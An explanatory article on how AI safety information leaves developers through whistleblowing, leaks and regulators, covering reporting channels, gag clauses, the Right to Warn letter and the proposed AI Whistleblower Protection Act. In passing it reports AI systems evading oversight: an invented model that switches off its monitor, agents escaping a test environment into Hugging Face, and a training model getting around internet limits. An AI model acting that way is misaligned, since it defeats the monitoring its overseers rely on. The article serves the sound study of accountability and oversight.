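# Whistleblowing and leaks of confidential safety information at AI developers

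## How safety information leaves an AI developer

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, log what goes wrong, and use those records to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of this information stays inside the company. The public reads the developer's own safety report, regulators receive somewhat more, and staff see the rest. Occasionally a staff member concludes that the company has misjudged a risk, or that outsiders should know about it, and has to choose where to take the information.

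Most of the argument about that choice concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Several laws define these companies by the computing power used to train their models. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks the rules on them, California's law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue over $500 million.

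### The records

The table below covers the four kinds of record that matter most. Each company decides who may open which files, so the third column gives the usual division of work rather than any one company's rules. The last column follows METR's summary of the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, some of which don't take effect until 2027 or later.

| Record | What it holds | Who normally works with it | What the law sends outside |
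|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Scores and transcripts from tests of a model's abilities and behaviour | The testers, the researchers training the model, the authors of the safety report | A public summary when the model comes out |
| Incident logs | Accounts of failures, such as a model escaping its test environment or a thief copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Security and monitoring staff, engineers, lawyers | Reports of the gravest cases to a state agency or the EU's AI Office |
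| Risk assessments | A judgement of how likely the model is to cause grave harm and whether the safeguards suffice | Risk staff, senior leaders, a board committee | A public summary at release; in California, also quarterly summaries to the state on risks from the company's own use of its models |
| Model design documents | Architecture, training methods, computing budget | The researchers and engineers who build the model | A description to the AI Office; very little to the public |

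Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons apply most strongly to design documents, but design choices can also matter for safety. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a September 2026 article about Astra, a model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Astra's design reportedly improves performance but leaves less of the model's reasoning visible to humans. Both competitors and the people who supervise the model would want to know this.

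### An invented example

Suppose a safety tester at a frontier developer gives a new model a long programming task on a company server. A separate program, the monitor, watches the model's actions and alerts a human when something looks wrong. In 3 of 100 runs, the model switches the monitor off and then finishes the task. The tester files a write-up and transcripts in the evaluation database, where about a dozen colleagues can read them. A month later, the company releases the model with a public safety report that describes the monitor as one of the safeguards. The report omits the three runs, and nobody has told the tester why.

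She has strong evidence about the test but almost none about the decision, which may have an innocent explanation. An engineer may have traced the shutdowns to a fault in the test set-up, or fixed the weakness and run the test again. Or somebody may have thought the result would delay the launch.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a more serious hypothetical case, in which a company finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that staff think anyone could bypass, and publicly misrepresents the tests. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain that even this company had broken the law. California's statute has since come into force, in January 2026, and a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can breach it. It is less clear whether an omission alone, like the one in the tester's case, would do so.

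### Leaks, reports and theft

An internal report is a concern that someone raises inside the organisation, with a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at the organisation to someone, inside or outside, who can act on the report. A tester who reports a danger to the board's safety committee is therefore a whistleblower, even though her report is internal.

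A leak is the release of confidential information to outsiders, usually the press, without the organisation's permission. A tester who sends her transcripts to a newspaper has leaked them, and most people would also call her a whistleblower. An employee who tips off a reporter about a launch date has also leaked, but is not a whistleblower. Reporting to a government agency is different from leaking to the press. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, tells staff that they are always free to make such a report and need not notify the company first.

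Theft means taking information without the right to do so. OpenAI lists it separately from media leaks in its list of misconduct, and gives the example of moving documents off the company's systems, "unless protected by law". The tester who describes the three runs by phone leaks without stealing anything, but if she copies the transcripts to a drive at home, the company may allege both. There were allegations of each kind in autumn 2026. Police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, and some weeks later the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it suspected of passing details of model designs to an outside researcher. The three deny breaking any rules.

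Safety information sometimes gets out by accident, as when someone leaves a draft risk assessment on a public web page. Management approves many other releases, from safety reports to private briefings by the press office. Readers of a news story that cites "people familiar with the matter" often cannot tell an approved briefing from a leak.

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Protection depends on who reports, what they report and to whom, so the law may protect an employee who sends transcripts to a regulator but not one who sends the same transcripts to a journalist. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm that an employer imposes because someone made a report. OpenAI's definition also covers isolating a person or singling them out, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Most disputes are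 about the employer's reason, since employers rarely deny that they dismissed someone, only that they did so because of the report.

Contracts can also restrict what employees say. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even with public facts. In May 2024, as Bullock and Arnold recount, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad versions of both or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements.

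### Anonymous and confidential reports

OpenAI accepts both anonymous reports, whose recipients don't know who sent them, and confidential reports, whose recipients know but promise not to tell. Compliance staff can reply to anonymous messages sent through the company's Integrity Line, and OpenAI says they have no access to metadata that would identify the sender. For other reports, OpenAI promises to share names only with people who need to know them.

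A confidential reporter relies on the recipient's promise not to reveal their identity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, noted in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI's commitment to ask for a reporter's consent before passing on their identity appears only in the appendix for EU countries. An anonymous reporter relies on the report's contents not revealing who wrote it, but only about a dozen people could have read about the three runs. Some industries have confidential reporting systems, which collect safety reports, hide reporters' identities and limit the use of the reports for punishment.

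### Six places to take it

The tester's manager is the obvious person to tell first. OpenAI tells staff that ordinary research and launch discussions are often the best place to raise AI safety concerns, because judging them takes so much context. The manager learns the details of the concern and who is raising it, and may be able to answer it immediately, for example by explaining that the monitor had crashed and sharing the new runs. The manager can also press for a correction to the safety report or take the concern higher. But if the manager is the person who cut the result, the concern can be shut down the same day.

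Some developers have internal channels for reporting safety concerns. OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, as well as an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting improvements. At OpenAI, the Compliance team handles reports, and its response depends largely on how the person reporting frames the concern. If they allege misconduct, such as an intentional breach of a safety policy, an investigator collects documents and interviews people. If they raise a safety concern, Compliance doesn't open a formal investigation but asks whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. It may stop there or take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security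 Committee, all of whom are close enough to a launch to change it. But AIWI found that the policy gives people who disagree with the outcome no way to appeal and no direct path to the board committee.

An embedded assessor is an outside safety evaluator who has working access inside a developer, under agreed limits on what the evaluator may publish. This route is new. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR had begun work on such terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Access at OpenAI is narrower. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive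 conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So at Anthropic the tester might describe the three runs to METR directly, while at OpenAI contacting Apollo could bring in the company before she had explained anything. An assessor has the skill to read the transcripts and can press the company about the omission, and perhaps publish a finding, but cannot order a correction.

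Staff can also misjudge or dispute what they may tell an outside evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that he and the other two fired researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information.

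A regulator has legal powers that these recipients lack. In California the tester could write to the Attorney General, and in Europe the AI Office takes reports through an online tool. Officials can compare her account with the company's filings, and under California's law a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The public may hear nothing unless a case follows. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But an agency that receives three transcripts may lack the expertise to understand them unless the tester explains them. Bullock and Arnold observe that often only the people who helped build a model can identify its risks.

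Legislators can question executives in public and change the law, though an individual member cannot fine a company or amend its safety report. OpenAI lists Congress among the outside authorities its staff may report to. A tester who reports to a congressional office has little say in whether the information stays with a few aides or comes out in a televised hearing.

The press reaches everybody, including competitors and people looking for weaknesses to exploit. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that more than two dozen sources had described unreleased models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Representative Greg Casar then said that Americans deserved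 to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A newspaper cannot compel anyone to act, so it depends on readers who can, and those readers have trouble checking what they read. The tester's transcripts would show whether her story was true, but they might also teach others how to defeat the monitor, and they would direct suspicion at the people who had access to them.

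### Three effects in dispute

Accountability means that a developer has to explain a decision, correct it or face consequences for it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections and press exposure have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. He is arguing for more such pressure, and his claim needs testing against particular episodes. Leaks could also reduce accountability. A company may respond to one by restricting access to its evaluation database, for example from a dozen people to three, and managers may avoid putting awkward judgements in writing. Fewer people could then notice the next omission.

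Regulators enforce rules by investigating, fining or suing companies, and inside information can help them decide which documents to request. But a press story alerts the company's lawyers at the same time as the agency, and the conduct it reveals may be legal. Developers who expect leaks may also volunteer less information to officials than before.

A leak's effect on people's willingness to report internally is the hardest to predict. If a leak gets the tester's result into the safety report after the hotline failed to, her colleagues may decide that the hotline is a waste of time. Or managers may learn that ignoring the hotline can lead to leaks, and start responding to reports properly. The company's response matters as much as the leak. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said they feared that the company's communications about their case had produced a chilling effect, in which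 people become less willing to speak because they fear what will follow. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a reply from OpenAI's research leaders, who said that the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, but staff who cannot see the evidence have to guess whom to believe.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Reporting internally also carries risk. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Internal reporting is not necessarily riskier than external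 reporting, since the figure may only reflect how many more people report internally.

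## The view that staff should be free to warn the public

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The signatories argued that developers know things about the dangers of their models that nobody else knows, and have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They said that many of these dangers involve no lawbreaking, so laws that protect people who report crimes don't help. Because governments were not overseeing the companies effectively, they argued, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and needed to be free to speak publicly when other routes failed.

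### Why insiders, and why the public

The claim about evidence is the easiest to defend. Outside researchers test models, sometimes before release, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the developer controls their access and can withdraw it when a researcher finds something inconvenient. Governments could demand tests, audits and incident reports, but in 2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the United States was unlikely to make most of these compulsory soon. Some states have since begun to, but they mostly require summaries that the company writes itself. In the invented example of the safety tester, nobody outside the company could learn that the model had switched off its monitor in three runs unless somebody inside told them. A DeepMind employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said that staff speaking out is often the only way people hear about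 harms.

Bullock and Arnold compare AI with file sharing to show how a danger can be legal. When Napster started in 1999, nobody was sure whether its service broke the law. By the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology. Judges at first found it lawful, and the Supreme Court did not reverse them until 2005. Sayidali and colleagues apply the point to the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They write that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government body.

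The claim about absent regulators is the most outdated. Staff can now take a concern to officials in California or the EU. The signatories based their case on the lack of effective oversight, so each working regulator weakens it. Regulators may still act too slowly, however. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a tester who expects a dangerous launch next week cannot wait that long.

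One further assumption goes unstated in the letter, which is that publicity gets results. The signatories had a recent example.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Willison (2024), a software developer, reproduced the main passage on his blog. The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Vox thought this stake was likely worth millions of dollars.

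Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he put nearly $2 million at risk, and the law offered him little protection. The press coverage saved him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology and links to a second Vox story, which drew on the company's own documents.

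On 23 May, about a week after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message to them, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. The word "most" left some doubt about who was still bound. A commenter in *openai fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message, and that anyone still under an agreement could not say so.

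The promise still left the company with some leverage. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Sayidali and colleagues note that staff at AI developers often depend on sales that the company organises. An employee who keeps every share may therefore still worry about being able to sell them.

Still, a few news stories got OpenAI to give up the contract within a week, which no court or agency had done. But this was an unusually easy case. Any reader could understand the contract, OpenAI could hardly deny having written it, and giving it up did the company little harm. A claim that a monitor is unreliable takes expertise to assess, and acting on it might delay a product. So although the episode is good evidence that exposure can change a developer's employment terms, the evidence that it can change a decision about a model is rather weak.

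### What the signatories asked for

The letter appeared less than two weeks later. Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
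2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with any of these recipients or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

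Under the fourth principle, once staff have an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, they should use it first. Until then, they remain free to go straight to the public. In either case, they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

It is debatable whether OpenAI has since met this condition. Its staff can report anonymously and write freely to regulators, but AIWI found no direct path to the board's safety committee, and the company may become involved if staff contact an outside assessor. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, so the employee has to decide.

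"Failed" is even harder to interpret. The process has plainly failed if Compliance ignores the tester's report for two months. It is less clear whether it has failed if Compliance interviews everyone involved and concludes, against her view, that the launch was reasonable. Counting that as failure could let staff take any sufficiently stubborn disagreement to the press, but not counting it would let a company satisfy the principle by hearing concerns and changing nothing. The letter would be stronger with a rule for this case, such as a right of appeal to someone outside the company.

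The principles also treat trade secrets differently from other confidential information. Saunders, a signatory, explains the difference in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret is information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information is a wider category that includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. On this account, the tester's three transcripts are confidential but probably not a trade secret. The distinction is less clear for a design like that of OpenAI's Astra, where competitors would want the same information that worries safety researchers.

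### Google DeepMind and Meta

The demand to be free to criticise came up again at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. On 21 October the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that her objection was based on existing military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that it made no exception for protected disclosures and that he had formally raised this with Google in September without result.

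Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on a Washington Post report, dozens joined a discussion about the clause on an internal messaging platform. Staff who spoke to the Post wanted Google to delete it from existing contracts. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extend the ban beyond employment. Google did not say whether it would amend the older contracts.

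The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement, but the dispute was about non-disparagement, so the request is more modest than it sounds. Deleting the clause would let a former researcher say that Google takes too many risks, but would not let her publish an evaluation. British law already voids such a clause to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure. One employee suspected the ban was unenforceable and said its purpose must then be to "basically intimidate people".

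Google's promise offers some protection, but a company can later decide to enforce a clause that remains in a contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy executive at Facebook's owner, Meta, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta went to private arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement agreement from her departure in 2017, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Under such an agreement, Meta did not need to prove that the book was false.

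The order did not keep her from Congress. She testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that Meta had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party, an account Meta disputes. McKinnon (2026) reports in *Hawley Investigates Meta's Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* that Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in July 2026, demanding information and accusing the company of trying to destroy her through the courts. Hawley is not a neutral observer of Meta, and his letter does not establish whether the company acted lawfully. But the case shows that a contract can obstruct someone who speaks to the public even while she remains able to speak to legislators. Anyone who thinks it matters that staff can warn the public has reason to want these clauses removed, whatever they think about leaking documents.

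### Warnings without documents

Four people who resigned in 2026 warned the public without releasing internal records. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. A reader can confirm that he held the job but can check nothing else in the warning.

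Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week in a New York Times essay about the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Readers need to take less of her argument on trust, because they can see whether a product carries advertisements and judge for themselves how that might affect its advice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported that month. Giving up money is some evidence that he meant the warning, but it is not evidence about any particular model.

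David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and published an essay in The Atlantic. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches and led the drafting of the current version of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, a method that "guarantees periodic failures", a phrase that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays from TechCrunch. He reasoned that there may be no second attempt if a loss of control could be irreversible.

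His examples were incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In another, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't automatically shut the model down as it should have. He also cited Anthropic's admission that a configuration error had disabled some of its safeguards. Outsiders can look up these incidents and judge whether they show a broken culture, but they can't check his account of daily work. Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports his view that the team was so busy testing and shipping models that it had little time to change anything fundamental. OpenAI answered that it can halt training or delay a launch when it needs to slow down.

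Leaked records differ in what they let outsiders check. The exit agreement proved what its terms were. The tester's transcripts would let an expert see exactly what the model did and ask the company to repeat the test, but they would not show why the company left the runs out of its report. The Axios story about unreleased models falls between a warning and a leak of records. The number of sources makes it unlikely that the story was made up, but readers have neither the sources' names nor the test results.

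### Two philosophical tests

The philosopher of business Richard De George set out conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, in work that discussed the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. He held that employees may go public if their company's product threatens serious harm to the public, they have told a superior, and, after getting no effective response, they have exhausted the internal channels, up to the board. In his view, they have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that publicity will bring about the necessary change.

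The tester would struggle to meet even De George's conditions for permission. Her three runs might point to serious harm or to a faulty test, and she may have no way of reaching the board committee. His conditions are stricter here than those in the Right to Warn letter, under which she could go public at once if her employer lacked an adequate anonymous process. The letter's position seems more reasonable for someone who would lose her job by complaining under her own name. De George's conditions have the advantage of giving the company a chance to say that it has already fixed the problem.

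De George is surprisingly lenient about evidence, however. He thinks employees need documents before they have a duty to speak, but not before they are permitted to, so Sharma's lack of specifics would not by itself count against him. This seems to misjudge the practical difficulty in AI. His view permits an employee to publish a mere suspicion, but an employee with convincing records has a stronger moral reason to speak and is also more likely to breach a confidentiality agreement by doing so.

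In her 1980 essay *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a combination of dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. She argued that dissenters should make sure that they are right and that the matter concerns the public. Because they are being disloyal to colleagues, they should go public only as a last resort, and because they are accusing identifiable people, they should treat those people fairly. Bok also thought that the warning should concern a specific and fairly immediate danger, not a vague foreboding.

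By this standard, Sharma's letter and Coxon's prediction are hardly whistleblowing, though they may still be right. Someone who expects a catastrophe in some years' time is making a forecast, and the public can weigh it alongside other forecasts without knowing a company's secrets. Robinson comes closer, since he names particular failures and a practice he thinks will produce more of them, although he blames a culture more than any individual. The tester comes closest because she could identify a model, a safeguard and a misleading report, so she would also have to take the most care to be fair to whoever wrote the report.

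Bok was wary of anonymous accusations, which are harder for the accused to answer and easier for others to dismiss. The signatories wanted anonymity because they feared retaliation. The two positions are compatible if anonymity is limited to reports that someone can investigate and question, as a regulator might through a secure channel. They conflict over anonymous stories in the press, where the accused may never learn what the source saw.

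### What insiders miss and what they select

Every insider sees only part of a large company, so a result that alarms one team may look harmless to another that built a second safeguard. This is a good reason to ask questions internally before going public, but a weaker reason to stay silent if nobody answers, because the company has the missing information and can usually publish it. For example, if an engineer corrected the test and the shutdowns stopped, the company can release the new runs. The exception is information that would also teach people how to defeat the safeguard. If the company withholds it for that reason, the public can't tell whether the accusation or the company's denial is correct.

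Critics also question the motives of those who speak out. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to deal with the attention, and insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Playtech.ro mentions allegations that some of the public resignations were part of a coordinated effort to spread distrust of AI and invite government intervention, which the people concerned deny. Even if the allegations were true of Robinson, the incidents he cites would still have happened. Such allegations, if true, would do much more damage to a warning like Sharma's, because readers have no reason to believe it except their trust in the person who wrote it.

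Selection is the most serious of these problems. A newspaper that printed three transcripts without the other 97 would make the model look far worse than the full set does, but the company had already made its own selection when it left those three out of its safety report. Readers would then have partial accounts from two interested parties, and a second leak might not help, because the next leaker also chooses what to copy. To settle the matter, someone has to read all hundred runs in the evaluation database and find out what the engineers did afterwards. A reporter cannot demand that access, but a regulator with the legal power can, and an embedded assessor may already have it.

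## The view that warnings should go to regulators, with legal protection

A regulator with the right powers could settle the argument over the safety tester's three runs. Officials could order the developer to hand over all 100 transcripts and the messages about the safety report, then question whoever wrote the report. They could do this without making public how to switch off the monitor. If the report was misleading, they could fine the developer.

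Officials can make little use of these powers if they don't know which documents to demand, so people who favour this route want the law to make it safe for staff to tell them. In a statement released by Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that employees know at first hand which practices may endanger the public, and that fear of retaliation should not silence them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide from AIWI, cites research crediting whistleblower protections with exposing 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This gives some reason to value tips from insiders, but fraud is illegal and usually leaves a financial trail, and the figures don't show how many of the informants would have stayed silent without legal protection.

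### The price of a report

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. As an illustration, suppose the tester earns $550,000, half in salary and half in equity, and would need a year to find similar work if her employer dismissed her. She estimates a 20% chance of being dismissed for reporting. With no remedy, the expected cost of reporting is 20% of $550,000, or $110,000.

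Suppose the law entitles her to double back pay if she wins her case. If the court counts only her salary, a win brings her twice $275,000, which exactly covers her loss. With an even chance of winning, she therefore has an even chance of losing $550,000.

| Remedy | Award if she wins | Average loss after a dismissal | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $550,000 | $110,000 |
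| Double back pay, salary only | $550,000 | $275,000 | $55,000 |
| Double back pay, salary and equity | $1,100,000 | $0 | $0 |

Even in the last row, reporting is not really free. She still faces a one-in-ten chance that the company dismisses her and the court rejects her claim, and few people would risk $550,000 on an even bet. The table also leaves out damage to her career and any trouble selling the shares she already owns. But a company that expects to pay may be less likely to dismiss her. If the chance of dismissal fell to 10%, the expected cost in the second row would fall to $27,500.

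### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025) would be the first federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists a companion House bill, H.R. 3460, introduced the same day.

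The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business. It sets no minimum for the business's revenue or computing power, so a contractor at a ten-person start-up would have the same rights as a researcher at OpenAI.

One of the two kinds of information that qualify is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone, such as a foreign entity, acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. An unprotected server holding a model's weights would count, but a model breaking out of its test environment would count only if the escape also exposed the model to theft.

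An "AI violation" can be a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond properly when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The second part matters most for safety staff, because many of the risks they worry about break no law. The tester could say exactly what the model did and which safeguard it defeated, so the danger she reports is specific. Whether it is substantial depends on what the model could do with nobody watching, and a model that can plan cyberattacks is much more dangerous than one that can only format spreadsheets.

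The tester doesn't have to be right, because the bill protects a report about conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, calls this a good-faith requirement, but the bill requires more than honesty. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a person of similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. The tester would be in a stronger position if she had first asked why the runs were missing.

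She could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects internal reports to a supervisor or to a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press. It also does not list outside assessors, so a conversation with METR would probably not be protected. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and gives no explicit right to copy documents, so an employer might argue that she lost her protection when she took the transcripts home.

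Under the bill, an employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a whistleblower for a protected report. No contract can waive the whistleblower's rights, including an agreement to take claims to private arbitration first. The ban on waivers would not have helped Sarah Wynn-Williams promote her memoir about Meta, because the bill does not protect disclosures to the public.

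If the company retaliates against an employee for her report, she files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under rules borrowed from the federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company can then defeat the claim with clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

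The bill allows court actions up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. It does not state clearly whether the earlier or later date applies, although the ten-year limit would be pointless if it were the earlier. But an employee must complain to the Secretary before going to court, and the aviation rules give workers only 90 days to do that. If that limit also applies under the bill, an employee who waits a year could lose her case despite the six-year limit. Congress should fix this in the text.

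An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The company pays no separate fine.

### Its progress through Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups urged its chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote.

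In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending on 5 November. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators of both parties used objections to stop several other bills in the last week before the election campaign, including one on children's online safety.

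Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44 and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Incoming committee leaders have promised more oversight of AI companies. But if the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, which looks achievable because three Republicans sponsored the original bill. The defence bill was a less certain route by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Congress as short of time and divided over military spending and Iran.

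### The FRONTIER Act and state protections

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report dangers, but it would not give the officials who receive their reports any new power to act. If the danger breaks no law, a federal agency might fully believe the tester's report and still be unable to stop the launch.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would partly fill this gap. It would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. A whistleblower's report would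 be much more useful to an official with these powers.

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would override state whistleblower protections. The concern comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June and later split into separate bills. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a provision in the draft under which federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

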